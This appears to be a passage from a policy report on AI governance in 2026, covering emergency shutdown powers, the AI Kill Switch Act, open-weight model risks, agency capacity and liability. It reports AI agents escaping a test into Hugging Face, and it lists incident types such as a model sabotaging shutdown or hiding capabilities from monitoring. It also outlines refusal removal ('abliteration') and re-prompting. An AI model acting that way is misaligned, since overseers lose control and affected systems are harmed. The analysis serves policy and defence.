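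The public evidence would have justified limiting Fable's security functions for a few days while officials tested the bypass, but it did not justify cutting off both models worldwide indefinitely. Classified evidence might change that judgement, but the government restored Fable once Anthropic had improved one filter, which suggests that the danger was never much broader than what that filter could block.

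### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would create a dedicated emergency power. Their announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. The details below come from the draft dated 13 July that Lieu's office posted, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

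The bill would cover companies that sell access to a large AI system and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At the prices assumed earlier, that is about 7 × 10^25 operations, and the number of operations would rise as computing became cheaper. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

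Each company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users or only particular accounts, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder controls, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside red-teaming or other structured testing:

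- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring;
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Homeland Security Secretary could determine that such an incident had occurred and order "proportionate" action, up to a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. Epoch AI's estimates imply that $20 million is less than a fifth of what Anthropic was spending each day on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, but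 a year of defiance at that rate would cost $7.3 billion.

The bill as drafted might not apply to either the Anthropic episode or the break-in at Hugging Face, although Lieu and Moran say it addresses both. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards while testing them, and no model had sabotaged a shutdown or hurt anyone. The order also requires an incident that "has occurred", so a serious but unexploited weakness would not be enough. A future Commerce Secretary with the same worry might have to use export law again.

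The definition excludes structured tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. A court might decide that the test ended when the agents left their intended environment, but Congress could easily settle the question by excluding only tests that stay contained. It could also add a trigger for credible evidence that a model is about to help cause severe harm.

There are also practical objections to kill switches. CyberScoop argues that they are not a simple solution, and a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that they would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. One danger is that an intruder who gained control of the switch could at once stop every hospital and utility that relied on the model. The bill does direct the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes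 the technical rules.

### What an emergency power needs

| | June order | AI Kill Switch Act, July draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no explanation | One of four kinds of incident has occurred |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | No limit stated |
| Reasons | None in the letter | A report to Congress; no express duty to give the company reasons |
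| Appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
| Restoration | No published criteria | None stated |

The bill is clearly better than the order on triggers and appeals, but it shares the order's worst fault: it doesn't require restrictions to end. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, possibly without knowing the reasons for the restriction. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which would have no deadline to rule. The restriction would stay in force throughout unless the court suspended it.

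Officials know least on the first day, so a better statute would let them act on credible evidence of a specific severe harm, but only for about a week. They should give the company written reasons within 24 hours, including the technique or incident that worries them. Renewing the order should require stronger evidence, a finding that no milder measure would work, and a judge's agreement. The draft SAFE AI Act's power to halt a model almost immediately would need the same limits.

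The order should also state what would end it. For a bypass like Amazon's, it could end once outside testers have tried the technique 300 times on the repaired model and failed every time, a test they could finish in a day. They should also try variations, because a filter can block the exact technique in a report and miss a similar one.

Under such rules, Anthropic would have had written reasons by 13 June. CAISI could have compared Fable with weaker models and tried the technique on harder flaws over the next few days. If it had found nothing worse, the order would have lapsed on 19 June. If the results had been worrying, a judge could have extended the order for Fable's security functions alone while Anthropic trained the new filter, and everyone else could have had the model back 12 days earlier than they did.

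### Speed and secrecy

The main argument against such procedures is that an attack may come before they are finished. If criminals are already using a bypass, they could break into a power company's network while officials are holding a hearing. American law has long accepted this kind of argument. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize food it considered rotten without a hearing first, because the owner could go to court afterwards. Urgency therefore justifies postponing a hearing, but not skipping it altogether. It is also a weaker reason for a permanent order than for a short one, since officials have time to gather evidence once the model is off.

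Secrecy is easier to justify in the first days. Publishing the details of a bypass would teach it to attackers, and explaining how officials learned of an attack might expose an intelligence source. But neither risk justifies withholding the technique from the developer, which needs the details to block it. A few employees with security clearances could read any classified part, and a judge could examine it in private. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick offered to hold a classified meeting for the same reason.

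The public can wait longer for an explanation, but should get one once the repair works. Anthropic's 30 June account describes the weakness, the comparison with other models and the new filter without revealing the prompts that Amazon used. The Commerce Department could have published something similar that day, including whether it thought the bypass gave attackers anything they did not already have.

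## Models whose weights anyone can download

In June, Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours because the weights were on machines it controlled. If it had published the weights on release day, the Commerce Department's letter three days later would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies, repair a safeguard in them or ban a user, and it usually doesn't know who has them.

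People who download a model's weights don't get the developer's filters or monitoring. They do get the refusals the model learned in training, but they can remove them. One technique, *abliteration*, finds and suppresses the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. Often users don't even need to remove the refusals. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a hacking task, testers simply asked again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. A regulator should therefore judge an open model as if it had no safeguards.

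### What open weights provide

Outside researchers can examine and alter an open model in ways that no hosted service allows, and AISI does some of its own safety research on such models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and nobody can withdraw or change the model without the hospital's agreement. Open models are also often cheaper. AISI put the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and, among open models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

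Open models also reduce dependence on a few companies and on the US government. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that restrictions on advanced American models were making businesses more interested in open alternatives. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" built on open models, which could free middle-sized powers from relying on the United States or China if enough of them pooled their purchases. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, is more suspicious of free Chinese models because the supplier can give away the weights and sell the products and services that go with them, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. That is a real danger, but a customer who already has the weights can at least keep using them after a dispute with the supplier.

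Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Some signatories, such as the chipmaker AMD, earn more when people run their own models.

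### How far open models trail

Testers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tasks, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, and counting the months between the two releases. For hacking, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model can build an exploit. In October, its *Open-weight models* reported that the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

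| Tester and tasks | Open model | Did about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
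| Epoch AI, general ability | Leading open models, January to May 2026 | Earlier closed models | 4 months on average |

AISI is less confident in the results from its simulated networks than in those from its short tasks, because it has fewer simulated networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

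A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Claude Mythos Preview at 57%. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index, so the lag could grow if developers of open-weight models struggle to repeat that jump.

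Open models may soon stop struggling to exploit software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. That is close to CAISI's figure for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. Z.ai's tests seem slightly more generous than CAISI's, since they gave GLM-5.2 a higher score (24%), and Epoch AI's broader index puts GLM-5.3 further behind. The same article describes a joint American and British test in July of Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

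### What a few months are worth

If a government keeps a closed model from the public, people will probably be able to download a similar one four to seven months later. The restriction is worthwhile if defenders can use those months to fix flaws, and some can. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity, and Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model about as good at hacking, came out in June, well after those fixes. In April, with early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

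Few software projects have a staff like Mozilla's, and publishing a repair can help attackers. Firefox's developers publish changes to the code before users receive the update, and attackers can see from a change where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such published repairs into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers of important software may therefore have to hide security repairs until the update is ready, and users will have to install updates within days.

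Polls described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so attackers had little time with them before the second poll. A poll of individuals would also miss most attacks on companies.

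### Testing a version altered for misuse

Regulators could require a developer to attack its own model as a criminal would before publishing the weights, by removing the refusals, training it further on dangerous material and giving it good tools. The developer would then run the dangerous-capability evaluations on the altered version. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models, and concluded that even the altered version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without removing its refusals, and says its safeguard results show only how easily people could misuse the model by prompting it.

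A rule should set a minimum budget for the developer's alteration of its model, because a developer that spends $500 will learn little about what an attacker could do with $50,000. Even a generous budget won't reveal every danger. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further, and more than doubled its ExploitBench score. Anyone with similar skill and computing power could have started from the same public weights. Few criminals have either, but a foreign intelligence service might. The regulator should therefore require a safety margin between the altered model's results and the level it considers unacceptable.

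### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on the full collection of text. For the others, a program first searched every document for terms linked to dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder filter, applied in the last stage of training, used a small language model to check those documents and keep the harmless ones. This two-step filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

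The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology that could contribute to a weapon. When the test gave them no list of answers to compare, they did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of the relevant science, but the filtering remained effective through about 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. One of them, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but it quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

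This is the best published evidence that an open model can keep a safeguard after release, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at the rental price assumed earlier. A serious attacker could afford hundreds of times as much computing, though finding enough good text might be harder. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might infer the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

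Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing facts in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied facts together. Filtering still leaves more of the work to the attacker, because an attacker who can find the facts needs the model less. Given the low cost, it makes sense to require filtering for biology, but not for hacking, where attacking and repairing systems take much the same skills. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers say they filter their training data but do not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. A law could at least require them to disclose this.

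### Delaying the weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that it would have no control over how the model was used once the weights were released. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

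Two weeks is long enough to warn maintainers but far shorter than the 90 days Anthropic normally gives them to fix flaws. A rule could let a developer sell access to a strong hacking model immediately but publish the weights only after, say, 120 days, or sooner if defenders had fixed the most serious flaws. Most customers would lose little. The wait would be harder on those who cannot send their data to the developer and on researchers who need the weights. A regulator could let some of them have early copies under contract, although each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

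### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Platforms such as Hugging Face distribute most open models, and a law could require them to check for a safety report before hosting a very capable one. They could also remove versions clearly altered for criminal use. This would stop casual users from finding the files, but determined users would share them directly.

Cloud providers have more leverage. At one byte per parameter, the 753 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 take up about 750 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least six high-end Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent the chips, and the provider could check the identity of customers who rent that many and cut off accounts used for attacks. Providers should not monitor everything customers do, because privacy is one of the main reasons for using open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export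 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only "at the right chokepoints".

Any protection from regulating cloud providers will probably be temporary. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. A cloud rule may therefore delay access to similar capabilities by about a year for criminals who cannot buy their own servers, and by very little for foreign governments.

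### A ban above a capability line

A government could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model with a specified capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Because nobody can reverse a release, the government needs less certainty about the danger to justify this ban than to justify restricting a hosted model. The developer could still sell access to the model with its own filters in place, so the public would keep most of the benefits.

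Restrictions on releasing a model's weights should depend on the danger the model poses. If the main danger is hacking, a delay is usually enough because developers can use the time to repair software, but a lasting ban is more reasonable if the main danger is biological.

### How the EU and US rules treat open models

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and the weights are public. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the exemption does not apply and the provider has all the heavier duties. Some of those duties, such as protecting the weights, make little sense once the weights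 are public, so whether the risk is acceptable has to be judged before release.

The definitions in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act do not exempt open models. They list releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This rule is sensible because a model that was safe behind filters may not be safe without them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 goes further and, according to Biometric Update, would prohibit open-source release of a covered model unless the developer was complying with the testing programme. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would presumably apply to publishing weights too.

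*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on American press accounts, says that the voluntary review the White House set up in August covers only closed American models, though open ones might be included later if their abilities jump. A 30-day review is most useful before a release that nobody can undo, as with open weights, so if either kind of model is exempt, it should be the closed ones.

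*Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how to publish an advanced model's weights. It proposes tiers that let developers release a model more openly as they demonstrate greater safety.

### When the leading open models are Chinese

One objection to all these rules is that they may bind the wrong companies. The Atlantic Council observes that the strongest open models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. If Congress stopped an American company from publishing its weights, criminals and the company's own customers could download the Chinese model GLM-5.3 instead. Just Security argues that shutting down open development in the United States would probably not slow China either.

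The existing laws might not cover GLM-5.3 even if Z.ai were based in San Francisco. The model uses 40 billion parameters per token, so by the formula given earlier, its first stage of training would have needed about 420 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Unless reinforcement learning took far more computing than that stage, the model falls below the American thresholds. Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which CAISI puts at $105 million, was about a fifth of California's revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

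One response is to make market access depend on compliance. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and under the Commission's guidelines this includes uploading it to a public repository. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product sold there takes on the provider's duties. For Z.ai, the maximum fine of €15 million would be more than a tenth of its 2025 revenue. These rules give a company with commercial ambitions a good reason to test its models properly, but they do nothing to stop a criminal who downloads the weights from a server in another country.

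The United States has been less systematic. In July, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. It had not done so by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), which describes a mixture of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, opposes a general ban on Chinese models because it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate. A ban would also fall almost entirely on lawful users.

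An agreement with China would apply to the developers themselves. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in July as a "historic opportunity", and free models earn China goodwill, so Beijing will be reluctant to give them up. But it also has reason to worry about models that can be used to attack Chinese banks. Uren reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include open-weight models. The agreement could be limited to testing altered versions, delaying models that are strong at hacking and withholding those that help people make viruses, which would leave nearly all open models unrestricted. Each side could check the other's compliance fairly easily by downloading and testing the published models.

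The objection also leaves out how far ahead the American companies are. If one of them had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, downloadable models would have caught up in a day, and attackers could have used it against Firefox while Mozilla was still fixing the flaws. A domestic rule is useful whenever a domestic model would be the first downloadable one with a dangerous ability. A regulator could estimate how many months sooner a release would make that ability available to download, and should allow the release if the answer is close to zero.

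### When capable models become cheap to train

Even a treaty that every large developer obeyed might not hold for long. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They start from a standard formula for how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as computing grows:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

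C is the amount of computing, and 1.7 is the error that remains however much computing is used. Because the exponent is small, each multiplication of computing brings a smaller improvement. Suppose two developers each start by spending $1,000 on a model. Better chips and methods multiply the effective computing that the same money buys by about 3.9 each year. One developer also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, while the other never spends more than $1,000 on a model.

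With these figures, the gap in loss grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then shrinks as both losses approach the same minimum, which the leader nears first. After ten years the gap is about 0.09, although the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating human text. Their data on models with small training budgets are inconclusive, though models that are cheap to run have caught up quickly. Models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability, as Anthropic's figures for its Sonnet models showed. A small advantage may decide a contest between an attacker and a defender.

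Regulators have to worry even if no one catches up with the leading developers, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack. If training methods became six times more efficient each year and chips 1.4 times cheaper, the cost of matching a model that takes $140 million to train today would fall to about $1,000 in under six years. With the slower progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, it would take nearly nine. Both trends could slow down, and a developer with $1,000 would still need data and skill.

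By then, no rule on large developers, hosts or cloud providers could keep that level of ability from people who wanted it. The same few years are available for slower defences, such as replacing old software in hospitals and making DNA suppliers check every order.

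## Who decides, who enforces and who bears the cost

A government that wants to delay a model's release, keep its weights private or switch it off must give some body the power to do so, and the bodies it could choose have very different strengths.

| Body | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical agency, such as CAISI | High, if it can hire | Days or weeks | Depends on who funds it and appoints its head | Good, if it publishes its findings |
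| Security department, such as the NSA | High on hacking, with access to intelligence | Hours | Independent of companies but not of the president | Weak, because much of its evidence is secret |
| Licensed private verifiers | High in their own field | Weeks or months | Weak, if the developer chooses and pays them | Through their licence |
| Courts | Low on technology, high on procedure | Days for an urgent order, otherwise months or years | High | Public reasons and appeals |
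| Developers | Highest | Immediate | None | Mainly to shareholders and customers |

Congress could have a technical agency test models and put its findings in writing. A security department could use those findings to order a halt of a few days, and a court would have to approve anything longer. Private verifiers would handle routine checks of companies' safety practices.

The government had no such arrangement when it blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that the order was based on an official risk assessment and cited CAISI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers and business leaders. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have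 used CAISI's assessment selectively. Outsiders cannot tell, because nobody has published the assessment.

### How much the agencies can do

The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A loan from a government technology fund raised the total for 2026 to about $15 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the US center, according to Transformer. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

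CAISI also has little protection from the White House, which removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, now also runs CAISI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, though CAISI's website carries one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, urged two White House officials to allow publication where possible. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will work for those two White House officials. Supporters of the move told ABC News that it might bring CAISI more attention and money, but it also makes it easier for the White House to suppress findings it dislikes.

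Congress has limited power to address this. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop a president from firing the single director of a powerful agency without cause. A law requiring officials to publish test results by a fixed date would be harder to get around, because they would have to break it openly.

More money would help too. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to operate at a minimal level and $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a day. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, but drew up the request before Mythos appeared. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish CAISI in law. The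 bill would authorise only $20 million.

The EU's AI Office is larger, but few of its staff supervise the most dangerous models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. The Commission's own figures, in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, are slightly higher, with over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the safety and compliance units at 71 people together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027 and a panel of 60 outside scientists to advise them.

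Hiring is an obstacle as well as money. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the office had still not hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed an adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford. The EU does have one structural advantage in that, as Christoph notes, a single body enforces its rules on general-purpose models, whereas 27 national authorities enforce its privacy law, some of them slowly.

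How well a duty to submit models for review works depends on how many staff the agency has, especially under a plan like OpenAI's, which lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. If developers submitted 60 models and major updates a year, and a team of six needed a month to review each one, an agency with 24 evaluators could finish 48 reviews, and a fifth of the models would reach the public unreviewed. If ten models arrived in the same month, the agency could review only four. Even with a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, it would then catch only about 32% of the dangerous models submitted that month, unless it chose well which four to review.

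Those 24 evaluators would cost $8.4 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, which is most of what Congress gives CAISI. Ten teams, enough to handle the busy month, would cost $21 million. Until an agency has that many people, the law should let it extend the deadline for the models it is most worried about.

### The Great American AI Act and the states

Building up a federal agency is also part of the argument over *preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. That December the president ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to CSIS.

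On 4 June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, proposed the draft Great American AI Act. The federal government would impose the kinds of duties California already does, add licensed verifiers, move CAISI out of NIST and give it $100 million a year. In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. They could still enforce general laws and laws on what happens after release. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) calls this "federalization".

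The sponsors and their critics disagreed about how many state laws the draft would preempt. Trahan's office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to find more laws preempted. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain meat. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court treated the sales ban as a way of doing so. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining the model.

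There is a good case for a single federal rulebook. A model is the same in every state, so California's legislature in effect makes rules for people who cannot vote in California. If one state required a developer to publish a test result and another required it to keep the result secret, the developer could not obey both. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and long experience of writing technical rules. Bullock points out that Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no agency express power to define those standards for AI. California has no realistic way to make xAI improve a safety framework that Bullock calls bare-bones.

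But the fifty rulebooks are still hypothetical. Three states have laws on frontier models, all similarly worded, and where they differ a company can usually follow the strictest. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's general 15-day deadline. States have acted while Congress has not, and federal drafters copied much of their draft from California. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling. The loss would grow over time, because the draft's bar on state laws would also block those that states might have passed in 2027, 2028 and 2029 in response to new dangers.

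The timing would matter as much as the wording. Khan, writing about a similar plan from OpenAI, warns that state law could disappear before the federal replacement works. If the draft had become law on 1 January 2027 and the bar had applied at once, the New York and Illinois laws would have lapsed on the day they took effect. Developers would not have had to hire a verifier until January 2028, one year into the three-year period.

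Bullock thinks the draft contains the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its bar on state laws is so broad that the draft would do more harm than good. He would accept Congress replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal duties if it left other state laws in place. It would be even safer to let each state duty lapse only once its federal counterpart is in operation.

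The states have been winning the argument over preemption so far. Transformer reports that the preemption clause left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed. The three main bills of December (the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) would all leave stronger state laws in place.

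### Making developers pay for harm

Approval depends on officials foreseeing what a model might do. Liability instead makes the developer pay after harm occurs, and the form of liability affects which precautions the developer has reason to take.

| Rule | When the developer pays | What it encourages | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | When it took less than reasonable care | Precautions a court would expect | Little reason to go beyond them |
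| Strict liability | Whenever its model causes the harm | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents | No effect beyond what the developer owns |
| Compulsory insurance | Through premiums, before any harm | Precautions the insurer can check | Insurers have little data for setting prices |

American judges often describe negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under this formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point, it would prevent $5 million in expected harm, so skipping it is negligent. But the victim has to identify the missing precaution, which is hard when only the developer knows which precautions were possible.

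Strict liability removes that problem. It also gives the developer a reason to consider whether to release the model at all, since it will pay even for accidents that happen despite every reasonable precaution. The draft SAFE AI Act moves toward strict liability for models' unintended actions. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that its maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability provisions to cover gaps in the AI Act.

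A company that could not pay for the worst outcome also has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance, saving society an expected $250 million a year. But the developer can lose at most $5 billion, so the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $25 million a year, and it is financially better off taking the risk.

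Compulsory insurance can correct this, but in this example the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had to carry about $35 billion of cover, at premiums that fell in line with the risk. The nuclear industry offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that covers, all the operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. A similar pool would give each AI developer a reason to watch the others. But insurers have almost no records on AI agents, compared with decades of records on reactors. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from business policies.

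Tracing harm to a developer can be even harder with misuse than with stray agents. Someone who made a deadly virus might have consulted three models and several textbooks, then deleted the conversations. The victims' families could not show which model helped, and each developer would argue that the criminal caused the deaths. Records can show whether a hosted model helped, but nobody keeps records for an open-weight model run on a criminal's own machine.

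In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil addresses the problem that developers may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe. When a model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of the larger disaster. If a break-in revealed a 0.1% chance of a $10 billion loss, the developer would pay an extra $10 million. The developer would thus pay while it still had money, but a jury would have to estimate a probability that experts cannot estimate to within a factor of ten.

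Liability is therefore a good supplement when a company can afford to pay for the losses, as it can for most break-ins by stray agents, but it does not adequately replace reviewing a model that might help kill thousands of people.

### What compliance costs, and whom it favours

There are few estimates of compliance costs for frontier models. The most direct comes from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which in September 2024 proposed requiring quarterly reports on very large training runs. It expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about two and a half full-time jobs, or under $1 million at IFP's figure for a technical employee. The proposal covered only reporting, and the bureau had a reason to estimate low because it wanted the rule.

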